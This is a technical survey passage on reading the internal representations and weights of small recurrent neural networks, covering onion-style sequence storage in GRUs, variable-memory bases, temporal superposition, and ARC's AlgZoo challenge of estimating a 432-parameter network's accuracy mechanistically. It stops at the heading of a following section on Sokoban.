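A network that has to read a list of symbols and then reproduce it must hold every symbol and its position in its state at the end of the list, whereas a sentiment classifier can keep a running total and discard most of what it reads. Training on this task rewards the network for keeping its input recoverable, so Ferrone and Zanzotto's objection that RNN training does not do this doesn't apply here. Whether an analyst can find the symbols in the state depends heavily on the coordinates the analyst uses.

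In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained GRUs on a million random lists of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. A marker followed each list, and the network then had to output the list in order, receiving each of its own outputs as its next input. Networks with 48 units reproduced 95 per cent of new lists without a mistake, those with 64 units reproduced 97 per cent, and those with 128 to 1,024 units reproduced practically all.

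### Symbols stored at different scales

The smallest networks seem to store all the symbols in the same directions of the state and mark each position by magnitude. The obvious method would be to give each position its own part of the state.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Let the vectors for four symbols be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1), and store the first symbol at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The list AB becomes

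1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.1)

To read the list back, the network scores each symbol by multiplying its vector with the state, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. A scores 1, B 0.1, C −1 and D −0.1, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0, 0.1), so B now has the highest score. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each symbol to reach the next.

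No fixed linear subspace isolates the second symbol. Reading a linear subspace means computing fixed weighted sums of the units, and the first symbol uses the same vectors as the second at ten times the scale. If changing the second symbol from A to C changes one of these sums by 0.1, changing the first from A to C changes it by 1. Any sum that doesn't depend on the first symbol therefore doesn't depend on the second either. The first unit, for example, is 1.1 for the list AA, 0.9 for AC, −0.9 for CA and −1.1 for CC, so no single threshold separates the lists that end in A from those that end in C.

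In a longer list, each symbol has to outweigh all the later ones together. This works if each scale is 0.4 times the one before, because the scales after any symbol then add up to less than 0.67 times its own. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with this rule and trained only its symbol vectors and output weights. It learned the task perfectly in all five runs. The ninth symbol has a scale of only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits the length of the list. But the GRUs learned such representations even with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many units stored the same information.

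A GRU can produce the shrinking scales with its gates. Its update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where z is a gate and u a candidate value. If a unit's gate is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 at three successive steps, the three candidates enter the final state with coefficients of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.10. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together as the list went on, which is what suggested the onion idea to the researchers. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so different groups of units kept different symbols.

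### Swapping symbols inside the state

Csordás and colleagues tested for separate subspaces by exchanging parts of the state between two runs. For example, they might run the network on "hdkc" and "bmaj", then copy the parts assigned to positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first. If each position has its own subspace, the network should output "bdac". Because subspaces need not line up with units, the researchers fitted a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions, leaving the GRU's weights unchanged.

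A second version of the test assumed that the network stores overlapping pairs of neighbouring symbols, such as "hd", "dk" and "kc". Pairs suit a network that receives its own outputs, because after outputting "d" it can find the pair that begins with "d". Such a network would need some further mechanism when a symbol occurs twice.

The onion test replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a scale that depended on the symbol's position. The researchers fitted one vector per symbol and a formula for the scale. The table gives each test's success rate in per cent, averaged over five networks of each size.

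| Units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The largest networks used a separate linear subspace for each position, and those with 256 units stored pairs. For the two smallest sizes, only the onion test worked. Its success depended on fitting the scales to the positions, and fixing the two main terms of the formula reduced its success rate to 21 per cent.

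The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the onion test also succeeded in large networks that used separate subspaces. The test's formula gives every unit its own scale at each position, so it can roughly imitate units that stop taking in symbols at different times. The case for onions in the small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear tests, which might have failed only because the search for subspaces was poor.

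Csordás and colleagues checked this by training GRUs that did not receive their own outputs. Such a network cannot peel an onion, because it isn't given the output it would need to subtract. With 64 units, these networks still solved the task, but the pair test now succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the onion test only 41 per cent. The search can therefore find linear subspaces in a network of this size when they exist.

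A linear probe that decoded the whole list at once was right 1 per cent of the time on the 64-unit networks with feedback and 89 per cent of the time on those without. On the networks with feedback, a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time reached 97 per cent. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the state.

The researchers argue that the networks use an onion because they lack room for a linear code. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a linear code needs 270 distinguishable directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 64-unit networks without feedback managed with linear subspaces. Feedback seems to matter at least as much, since it makes the more compact code usable. The advantage of feedback was clearest at 48 units, where networks without it did noticeably worse at the task.

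### Methods that look for directions

Many current methods for reading neural networks rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of internal values. The strong version is that networks represent all features this way, and the weak version is that they represent at least some. Methods that rely on the hypothesis include linear probes; sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary; and steering vectors, which researchers add to a state to change a model's behaviour.

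These methods could find the direction for A in an onion but not what it means, because the same direction stands for "A is first" or "A is second", depending on its size and on what else is in the state. The weights are also harder to read. A matrix M turns the state x + 0.1y into Mx + 0.1My, so it applies the same operation to both symbols. Only the non-linear steps, such as choosing the highest score, treat the first symbol differently from the second. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that if representations turn out not to be linear, how to think about weights becomes an open question again.

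Whether an onion counts as non-linear depends on the definition. Olah proposes that in a linear representation, features combine by addition, and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. An onion state meets the first condition because it is a sum, but it fails the second because lengthening the vector for A changes the symbol's position instead of its intensity. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list onions as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. They also argue that any such claim must specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

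Csordás and colleagues studied only GRUs on one artificial task, and the networks with plenty of units used directions instead. An onion also has to be read in order, or in reverse, so a network that needs the fifth symbol first can't use it. The researchers see a reason to expect something similar in large language models, which have to represent far more features than they have dimensions, but they didn't test this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) wrongly cites their experiments as including small language models.

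*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) provides separate evidence against the strong version in large models. It found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A circle is less disruptive than an onion because it lies in a plane that an analyst can isolate. Olah expects most methods to work on such features after small changes.

### A basis of variable memories

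Even when a network gives every item its own subspace, each unit can mix several items. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) tried to undo this mixing in plain tanh networks. In their main task, a network reads eight vectors, each with eight values of 1 or −1. It then has to repeat them over and over without further input, not even its own outputs.

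They theorise that the network stores each vector in a "variable memory", a subspace of the state, and moves the contents along by one memory at every step. With three memories holding one number each, the recurrent matrix would have the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). This matrix moves the second number into the first memory, the third into the second and the first into the third, so (a, b, c) becomes (b, c, a). New inputs enter the third memory, and the network reads its output from there.

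Nothing in training favours giving each memory its own unit. In a three-unit network, for example, the first memory might lie along the direction (1, 1, 0), the second along (2, 1, 1) and the third along (1, 2, 0). The recurrent matrix that does the same job then has the rows (0, 1, 0), (3, −1, −4) and (−1, 1, 1), which look nothing like a shift. The table shows this network's steps after it has read the numbers 1, −1, 1.

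| Step | Values of the three units | Contents of the three memories | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of input | (0, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | |
| 1 | (2, 2, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | 1 |

An analyst can work out these directions from the weights. New numbers enter along (1, 2, 0), the direction given by the input weights. Multiplying this vector by the recurrent matrix gives (2, 1, 1), the direction of the second memory, and multiplying again gives (1, 1, 0), the direction of the first. If W is the recurrent matrix and B is the matrix whose columns are the three memory directions, then B⁻¹WB is the simple shift matrix.

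Karuvally and colleagues applied the same idea to trained networks, building the new basis from the output weights and leaving out directions in which activity dies away. In this basis, the recurrent matrix of a 128-unit network showed eight memories, each passing its contents to the one before it, with the first passing its contents to the eighth. The hidden states, which had looked patternless, showed the input vectors moving through the memories. In a second task, the network had to compute each new vector from the previous eight, and the matrix showed the eighth memory receiving a combination of the contents of all eight. This counts as reading the weights in the strong sense because each block of the transformed matrix has a stated function.

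### How well the shift matrix fits

A change of basis leaves a matrix's eigenvalues unchanged, so researchers can test the theory without finding the memories. The three-memory shift has eigenvalues at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the complex plane, and eight memories give multiples of 45 degrees. Karuvally and colleagues made a linear approximation of each trained network and compared the angles of its eigenvalues with the predicted ones. They ignored the eigenvalues' magnitudes, because tanh stops the state from growing without limit.

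They tested four tasks, two network sizes and three penalties on large weights, with 20 training runs. Under the strongest penalty, the networks learned nothing. In 12 of the other 16 settings, the average error was below 0.012 radians, or less than one degree. In the remaining four, the learned matrix had a different rank from the predicted one, so they could not compare the two. One of these was a 64-unit network that repeated its input with 97 per cent accuracy. The theory requires exactly 64 dimensions for this task, but the network used fewer.

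The match is to be expected in a linear network. If such a network repeats any eight vectors forever, it must return to the same outputs every eight steps, so its eigenvalues must include the predicted ones, whatever its individual weights are. The test showed that tanh networks, which could have done something else, also behaved almost linearly.

One network had to store 16 vectors of five bits each, 80 bits in total, but activity persisted over time in only 63 directions of its state. It must have used a non-linear code to fit all the bits, and its states remained hard to interpret after a change of basis.

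Karuvally and colleagues also warn that the reading is sensitive to small errors in the basis, and that the memories may sometimes not become visible even though the eigenvalues match. For example, suppose that a network has two units and that its two memories lie along the nearly parallel directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). If each memory holds a 1, the state is (2, 0.1). An analyst who estimates the second direction as (1, 0.05) will conclude that the memories hold 0 and 2. Karuvally and colleagues suggest that one could repair a network by editing the transformed matrix, which would be a good test of the basis, but they report no such experiment.

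In *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024) repeated the eigenvalue test on networks with biases and found a match in the same 12 settings. They describe the moving contents of memory as a wave, whereas memory is usually pictured as a set of fixed slots. In *Geometry of Naturalistic Object Representations in Recurrent Neural Network Models*, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied a different task, in which networks compared pictures with ones seen a few steps earlier. These networks also kept items in subspaces that depended on how long ago the items had arrived.

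### More past inputs than dimensions

The shift matrix needs one dimension for every number it stores. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied networks that have fewer dimensions than this. Their task was to output each input after a fixed delay. If the update is linear, the state is

hₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + …

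where w₀ is the vector of input weights and each later w is the previous one multiplied by the recurrent matrix. Every input therefore has a direction that depends on its age.

With a delay of three steps, the network has to hold four inputs at once, aged 0 to 3. Two units can do this if inputs are rare. Take the update

u ← −0.5v

v ← 0.5u + 8x

and let the output be ReLU(u). The table shows what happens after a single input of 1.

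| Age of the input | State (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 8) | 0 |
| 1 | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.25, 0) | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −0.125) | 0 |
| 7 | (0.0625, 0) | 0.0625 |

The state turns by 90 degrees and halves in length at each step. It points towards positive u only when the output is due and again, much more weakly, four steps later. This works because the ReLU on the output turns any negative u into 0. But if a second 1 arrives two steps after the first, u is 1 − 4 = −3 when the first 1 is due to be output, so the network outputs 0.

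Trained two-unit networks with a linear update and a ReLU output behaved much like this. When inputs were rare, the networks spread the directions of the inputs they still needed over about 270 degrees, as in the example. When inputs were frequent, they kept these directions within about 90 degrees. The change between the two arrangements was abrupt. Networks that also had a ReLU in the update could erase an old input at once, by moving it to where both units are negative, instead of letting it fade.

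The packed network is consistent with the known limits on memory. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, cites a proof that the memory capacity of a linear network is at most its number of units, where capacity means how well a linear output can recover past inputs. The packed network stores more by using a non-linear output and by giving wrong answers when inputs collide.

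A recurrent network quickly runs out of capacity when each step brings several separate features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that holding d features for a delay of k steps means keeping track of d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age. Given five features of unequal importance, Sharma and colleagues' two-unit networks kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only the most important one with longer delays. They either kept a feature for the whole delay or dropped it, since a feature that fades before it is due doesn't help with the task. With ten features and a delay of two steps, networks with more units kept more features in this way. The best networks with 100 units and 75 features output their kept features at the right time, and also used the ReLU on the output to hide the strongest of the inputs that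 were not due.

Sharma and colleagues concede that their assumption that inputs are rare over time may be a strong one. Text supplies a new word at every step, although any one feature of a word may be rare. Their analysis also assumes that features are directions, which does not hold for the onion networks. When the update is linear, an analyst can calculate the direction for every age from the weights, using the same repeated multiplication that finds the variable memories. With a ReLU in the update, this calculation is reliable only when inputs hardly ever overlap.

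## A 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number

Karuvally and colleagues could assign a function to each block of a transformed weight matrix, but an explanation can give every block a sensible function and still miss something important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a demanding test of whether an analyst fully understands why a network does well. The analyst should be able to work out from the weights how well the network does.

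In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks to try this on. It contains RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 1, 3, 2, the answer is position 3. These networks are plain RNNs with ReLU units and no biases, so all their parameters are weights.

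Each input is a single number. After the last input, an output matrix turns the final state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The table shows three of these networks. The accuracy figures are for lists of numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

| Units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy (per cent) | Fully understood, according to ARC |
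|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5 | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3 | No |

A programmer could solve this task in a few lines of code, so the difficulty lies entirely in how the networks do it.

### Accuracy without sampling

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its structure rather than inferred from test results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that reads strings of n bits. Suppose a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 strings. Sampling would put the average at about 1. The mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the structure connects those 100 strings with the untested ones. The estimate can rise to 1 only when someone finds out why the output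 is always 1.

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a list of ten numbers, an analyst who had not yet looked at the weights might estimate the network's accuracy at 10 per cent, the rate for random guessing. ARC therefore uses two measures of quality.

One measure is the estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with that of random sampling. Running the 432-parameter network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so testing it on 1,000 random lists takes about three million and would typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic method would have to come equally close with the same number of multiplications. ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so a lucky guess doesn't count. ARC conjectures that every network has a method that matches sampling,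 if the method is given suitable advice about the network's structure.

### Surprise accounting

The other measure adds the surprise left in the network's performance after it has been explained to the surprise in the explanation itself, both counted in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, each true or false, and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output could just as well have been "false", so the surprise is 256 bits.

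Suppose an analyst notices that the last gate is an OR gate. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which makes the result less surprising. The total falls to about 107 bits, including one bit for specifying that the gate is OR and not AND. The analyst then finds that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half. A statement or its negation is always true, so the output needs no further explanation. The analyst still has to check that the gates in the two halves match up in this way, which brings the total to 23 bits.

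In ARC's terms, an analyst fully understands a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, uses ten bits. The number used in training is unknown, but it is at most the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

These counts depend partly on which alternatives the analyst considers. The OR gate counts as one bit only if the only alternative was an AND gate, and it would count as more if other kinds of gate had been possible. Whether surprise and optimisation match closely is therefore a matter of judgement.

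### Two units that compare two numbers

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a hand-built version that always finds it. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and its other weights form two matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Output | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

If the two units are u and v, the update is

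uₜ = ReLU(−uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

vₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

and the scores for the two positions are u − v and v − u. The next table follows two lists through the network, starting with both units at zero.

| List | State after first number | State after second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | Position 1 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | Position 2 |

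The network needs two units because a ReLU unit cannot hold a negative value. A positive first number, x₁, goes into u, and a negative one goes into v with its sign reversed. In both cases, when the second number, x₂, arrives, the recurrent weights make the input to u equal x₂ − x₁ and the input to v equal x₁ − x₂. The units then hold ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and at most one of these is above zero.

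### Why the trained network errs once in 13,000 lists

ARC rescales the trained network's units so that the input weights become exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change a ReLU network's behaviour. The other weights are less tidy than those in the hand-built network, but they all have the same signs. Each unit's weight to itself lies between −1 and 0, and each weight from one unit to the other is 1 or more.

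Suppose, for illustration, that u has a weight of −0.8 to itself and 1.2 to v, that the output weights are those of the hand-built network, and that the first number is positive. After the second number, u is ReLU(x₂ − 0.8x₁) and v is ReLU(1.2x₁ − x₂). The network should choose position 2 if x₁ is larger and position 1 if x₂ is larger, so v − u should have the same sign as x₁ − x₂.

| Second number | Units above zero | v − u |
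|---|---|---|
| More than 1.2x₁ | u | 0.8x₁ − x₂ |
| Between 0.8x₁ and 1.2x₁ | u and v | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Less than 0.8x₁ | v | 1.2x₁ − x₂ |

In the top row x₂ is so much larger than x₁ that v − u must be negative, and in the bottom row it must be positive. The exact weights matter only in the middle row, where the two numbers are close. There the answer is right for every list because 0.8 and 1.2 add up to 2, which gives the two numbers equal coefficients. Training therefore has to find recurrent and output weights that balance, but they don't have to be exactly −1 and 1.

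A negative first number gives three more cases of the same kind, so six formulas cover every list. ARC found that, in the two cases where the numbers are close, the trained network's coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. If the coefficient of x₁ is too large by that amount, the network changes its answer at x₂ = 1.0005x₁ instead of x₂ = x₁. It would then give the wrong answer for the list (1, 1.0003).

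The error rate follows from geometry. Treat each list as a point in a plane, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. The network gives wrong answers in the thin wedge between the line where the numbers are equal and the line where its answer changes. With slopes of 1 and about 1.0005, these lines are 1/4,096 of a radian apart. There is one wedge for positive first numbers and one for negative first numbers, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The share of lists inside the wedges is therefore

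(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise. Ten are for the signs of the weights, and four are for whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1. Another four are for which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases where the numbers are far apart. The remaining 22 are for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two cases, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The four coefficient comparisons seem to repeat the checks on the recurrent weights, as the 0.8 and 1.2 in the table suggest, so 36 bits may be enough. Either way, more than half of the total comes from the near-equality of the coefficients. Training probably had to produce that near-equality to make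 the network so accurate, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

This is a reading of the weights in the strictest sense, and it even predicts how often the network fails.

### Symmetry in the 32-parameter network

The analysis above amounts to checking every linear region, which is a set of lists for which the same units are above zero at each step. Within a region, each ReLU either passes on its input or gives zero, so the scores are weighted sums of the inputs. The 10-parameter network has only six regions, but ARC points out that the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. A recurrent network gets deeper as the list gets longer, because each extra entry applies the update once more, which adds a layer.

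For 16 units and ten steps, there are 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns of units above and below zero. Most can never occur, but far too many remain to check one by one. Surprise accounting also rules out this approach. The 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, at 32 bits each. If checking each region adds at least one bit of surprise, an explanation that lists more than about 14,000 regions has more surprise than the weights can account for. Sampling would also take much less computation than going through the regions.

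With four units and three numbers, there are so many regions that ARC did not consider checking them all a satisfactory explanation, so it used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of u and v. The three regions with a negative first number therefore mirror the three with a positive one, and an analyst needs to check only half of them. Symmetries in a trained network are only approximate, so treating them as exact reduces computation and surprise but makes the estimate less accurate.

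ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis led to a hand-built network that is 99.99 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for the trained one.

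### A running maximum in units 2 and 4

For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for units whose values have a recognisable meaning. After rescaling, it noticed that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Rounded to whole numbers, their weights give

unit 2 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

where the right-hand sides use the values from the previous step. The table shows what happens with the inputs 1, 3 and 2.

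| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum of units 2 and 4 is the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 is set to the previous maximum and unit 4 to the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds it. When 3 arrives, the previous maximum is 1, so unit 4 becomes 2. When 2 arrives, it doesn't exceed 3, so the ReLU sets unit 4 to zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so the description holds for lists of any length, at least with the rounded weights. Since both units start at zero, the running maximum stays at zero until the first positive number.

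This circuit depends on the ReLU because a linear update cannot compute a maximum. An analyst can easily see the step's purpose from two input weights and four recurrent ones, although Ferrone and Zanzotto would count the ReLU among the obstacles to interpretation.

### Maxima that leave out one number

Units 6, 7 and 1 build on the running maximum. Each stores a maximum minus the latest input. The latest input is 0 after the list 1, 3, 2, 0, so the units hold the maxima themselves.

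| Unit | Update | Number left out | Value after 1, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x) | None | 3 |
| 6 | ReLU(unit 2 − x) | Last but one (the 2) | 3 |
| 1 | ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x) | Last but two (the 3) | 2 |

Unit 6 leaves out a number because unit 2 is always one step behind. When the 0 arrives, unit 2 still holds the maximum of 1 and 3, without the 2. Unit 1 leaves out the number one step further back, which here is the 3. Just before the 0 arrives, units 2, 4, 6 and 7 hold 3, 0, 0 and 1, and 3 + 0 + 0 − 1 gives 2, the maximum of the list so far without the 3.

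Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the pattern by hand to a 22-unit network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network finds the second-largest number with 99 per cent accuracy.

The ten maxima alone are not enough to solve the task, because they show where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is, but not where the second-largest is. For example, the lists 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2, 3, 1, 0 have the same leave-one-out maxima (3, 2, 3 and 3), but the second-largest number is in position 3 in the first list and position 1 in the second. An explanation of the trained network must therefore include some other way of tracking position. Also, in about 1 per cent of random lists of ten, fewer than two numbers are positive, and leaving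 out the largest then gives 0 instead of the second-largest number.

The hand-built 22-unit network also does not describe the trained network, which has only 16 units. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. Units 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are readable, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to be analysed by the same method. The weights leading into the five readable units, from the input and from other units, make up 85 of the 432. The rest are the 187 weights leading into the other 11 units and the 160 output weights.

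Even the five units behave only approximately as described. Small deviations from whole-number weights matter more for units that combine several others, such as unit 1. ARC did not work out how large the resulting errors become, so it has no useful estimate of the network's accuracy.

### Attempts by readers

Other people soon tried to complete the analysis. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader examined the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive through the recurrent weights. A simple formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this input, and for about 95 per cent in some subsets of the data. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, and the multipliers depend on how long ago the largest number arrived.

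ARC's algebra predicts such a formula for units 1, 6 and 7. A leave-one-out maximum is the largest number so far, or the second-largest if the largest is the one left out. The fit suggests that unit 8 has a similar role. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produced these values, had not examined the other units closely and did not know how the network kept track of the second-largest number's position.

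Martin Keane, another reader, found that removing almost any single unit badly damaged accuracy, so the 11 units that ARC could not interpret do contribute to the network's performance. When Keane set every number in a list to zero except the two largest, the network always gave the right answer, and its behaviour became easier to follow. On these lists, the hidden state moved along a spiral as the network read each number, and its angle indicated a position in the list. The output weights then converted this angle into a score for each position.

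A second, smaller pattern recorded which of the two numbers had come first. Suppose one list has a 3 in position 4 and a 2 in position 7, and another list swaps them. The network's final states for the two lists are very similar, but the right answer is position 7 for the first and position 4 for the second. According to Keane, the network separated such cases by shifting the state in opposite directions. The shift was about a quarter of the size of the main spiral and lay in nearly the same few dimensions.

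Jacob Hilton, who wrote the *AlgZoo* post, asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. To do so, he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network ran. Hilton thought Keane was getting close.

Keane then examined which ReLU units were above zero at each step. Once this pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear, so multiplying their matrices gives a single matrix that maps an intermediate state to the final one. The patterns were quite stable after a large input. Each pair of positions for the two numbers has its own matrix, but the matrices had simple effects on the scores. Three directions accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the scores when the largest number came first, and one direction accounted for 87 to 93 per cent when the second-largest came first.

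This is closer to what Hilton asked for, because the matrices come from the trained weights, though Keane was not sure that it fully met the request. The simplified lists are also a serious limitation. The network makes no mistakes on them, so analysing them alone cannot explain why it gets 4.7 per cent of ordinary random lists wrong. Those errors must depend on the other eight numbers, which Keane had set to zero.

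### Progress on the challenge during 2026

ARC challenged researchers to design a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. By mid-November 2026, ARC had announced no solution. Its later results concern an easier kind of network.

In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* described a method for feedforward networks with random, untrained weights. The method uses the known distribution of the inputs to calculate, layer by layer, the means and variances of the units and the correlations among groups of them, without running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of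 computation. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code.

Unlike these networks, the 432-parameter network is narrow, trained and recurrent. The method assumes that the values in each layer nearly follow a normal distribution and tracks only the simplest deviations from it. That works in wide random networks, but training can make specific, complicated correlations important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to learn this information alongside the weights during training.

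In *Competing with sampling*, ARC predicts that even random RNNs will be much harder to analyse than random feedforward networks, because applying the same weights repeatedly can produce structure by chance. It links this to RNNs' ability to run any computer program, which also underlies the undecidability results. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods, but that too concerns random feedforward networks.

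### Understanding without an accuracy figure

ARC's standard is looser than mathematical proof. A proof about a network's accuracy has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between the network's parts, even those that don't matter in practice. ARC thinks this makes proofs about large networks unrealistic. A mechanistic estimate may instead assume that two parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, and ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than those bounds did.

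The standard still seems too strict as a definition of understanding, though. If the coefficients in the 10-parameter network differed by 10 per cent instead of 1 part in 2,048, it would misjudge about 1.5 per cent of lists, some 200 times as many as the real network. But it would still work by comparing the two numbers, and someone who knew only the signs and rough sizes of its weights would understand that. The exact error rate depends on how closely training has matched the coefficients.

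Analysts have successfully read the weights of the running-maximum circuit, even though they still can't work out the accuracy of the whole network. Anyone who understands the circuit can predict that setting unit 2 to 5 and unit 4 to 0 will keep the maximum at 5 until a larger number arrives.

A good estimate also might not help anyone understand the network. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. It wants an algorithm to use these explanations. Hilton therefore calls the approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Even if such an algorithm estimated the 432-parameter network's accuracy perfectly, Ferrone and Zanzotto could still say that no person had interpreted the network.

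The main argument for a strict standard is that it exposes gaps that a persuasive description can hide. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between an algorithm that suits a network's design and the algorithmic meaning of one particular set of trained weights. The leave-one-out maxima look like a solution to the task, and a hand-built 22-unit network that uses them is more accurate than the trained one. This shows that ReLU units can solve the problem in this way, but not that the trained network does. An analyst who had to deduce the accuracy of 95.3 per cent could not overlook the difference.

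The standard also suits ARC's purpose of detecting rare but disastrous behaviour in AI systems. If a system fails once in a billion cases, sampling will almost certainly miss the failure. A broadly correct description of the system may also miss the failure, because it leaves out the small deviations that matter for this purpose.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that everything in a neural network has an explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the names occur together in its training data, and there may be little more to explain. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC accepted that facts about the data may have to be taken as given, but maintained that everything in a purely computational system should be explicable. The second-largest-number networks are a fair test of that claim. Their task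 has an exact rule and their inputs have a known distribution, so a failure to explain them cannot be blamed on unexplained facts about the world.

Predicting which inputs the network gets wrong is a less demanding test, and it would also suit extracted automata. The 432-parameter network fails on about one random list in 21, so there are plenty of mistakes to study. What is known about the five readable units and the spiral code is not yet enough to predict them.

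## A network that plans moves in the puzzle game Sokoban

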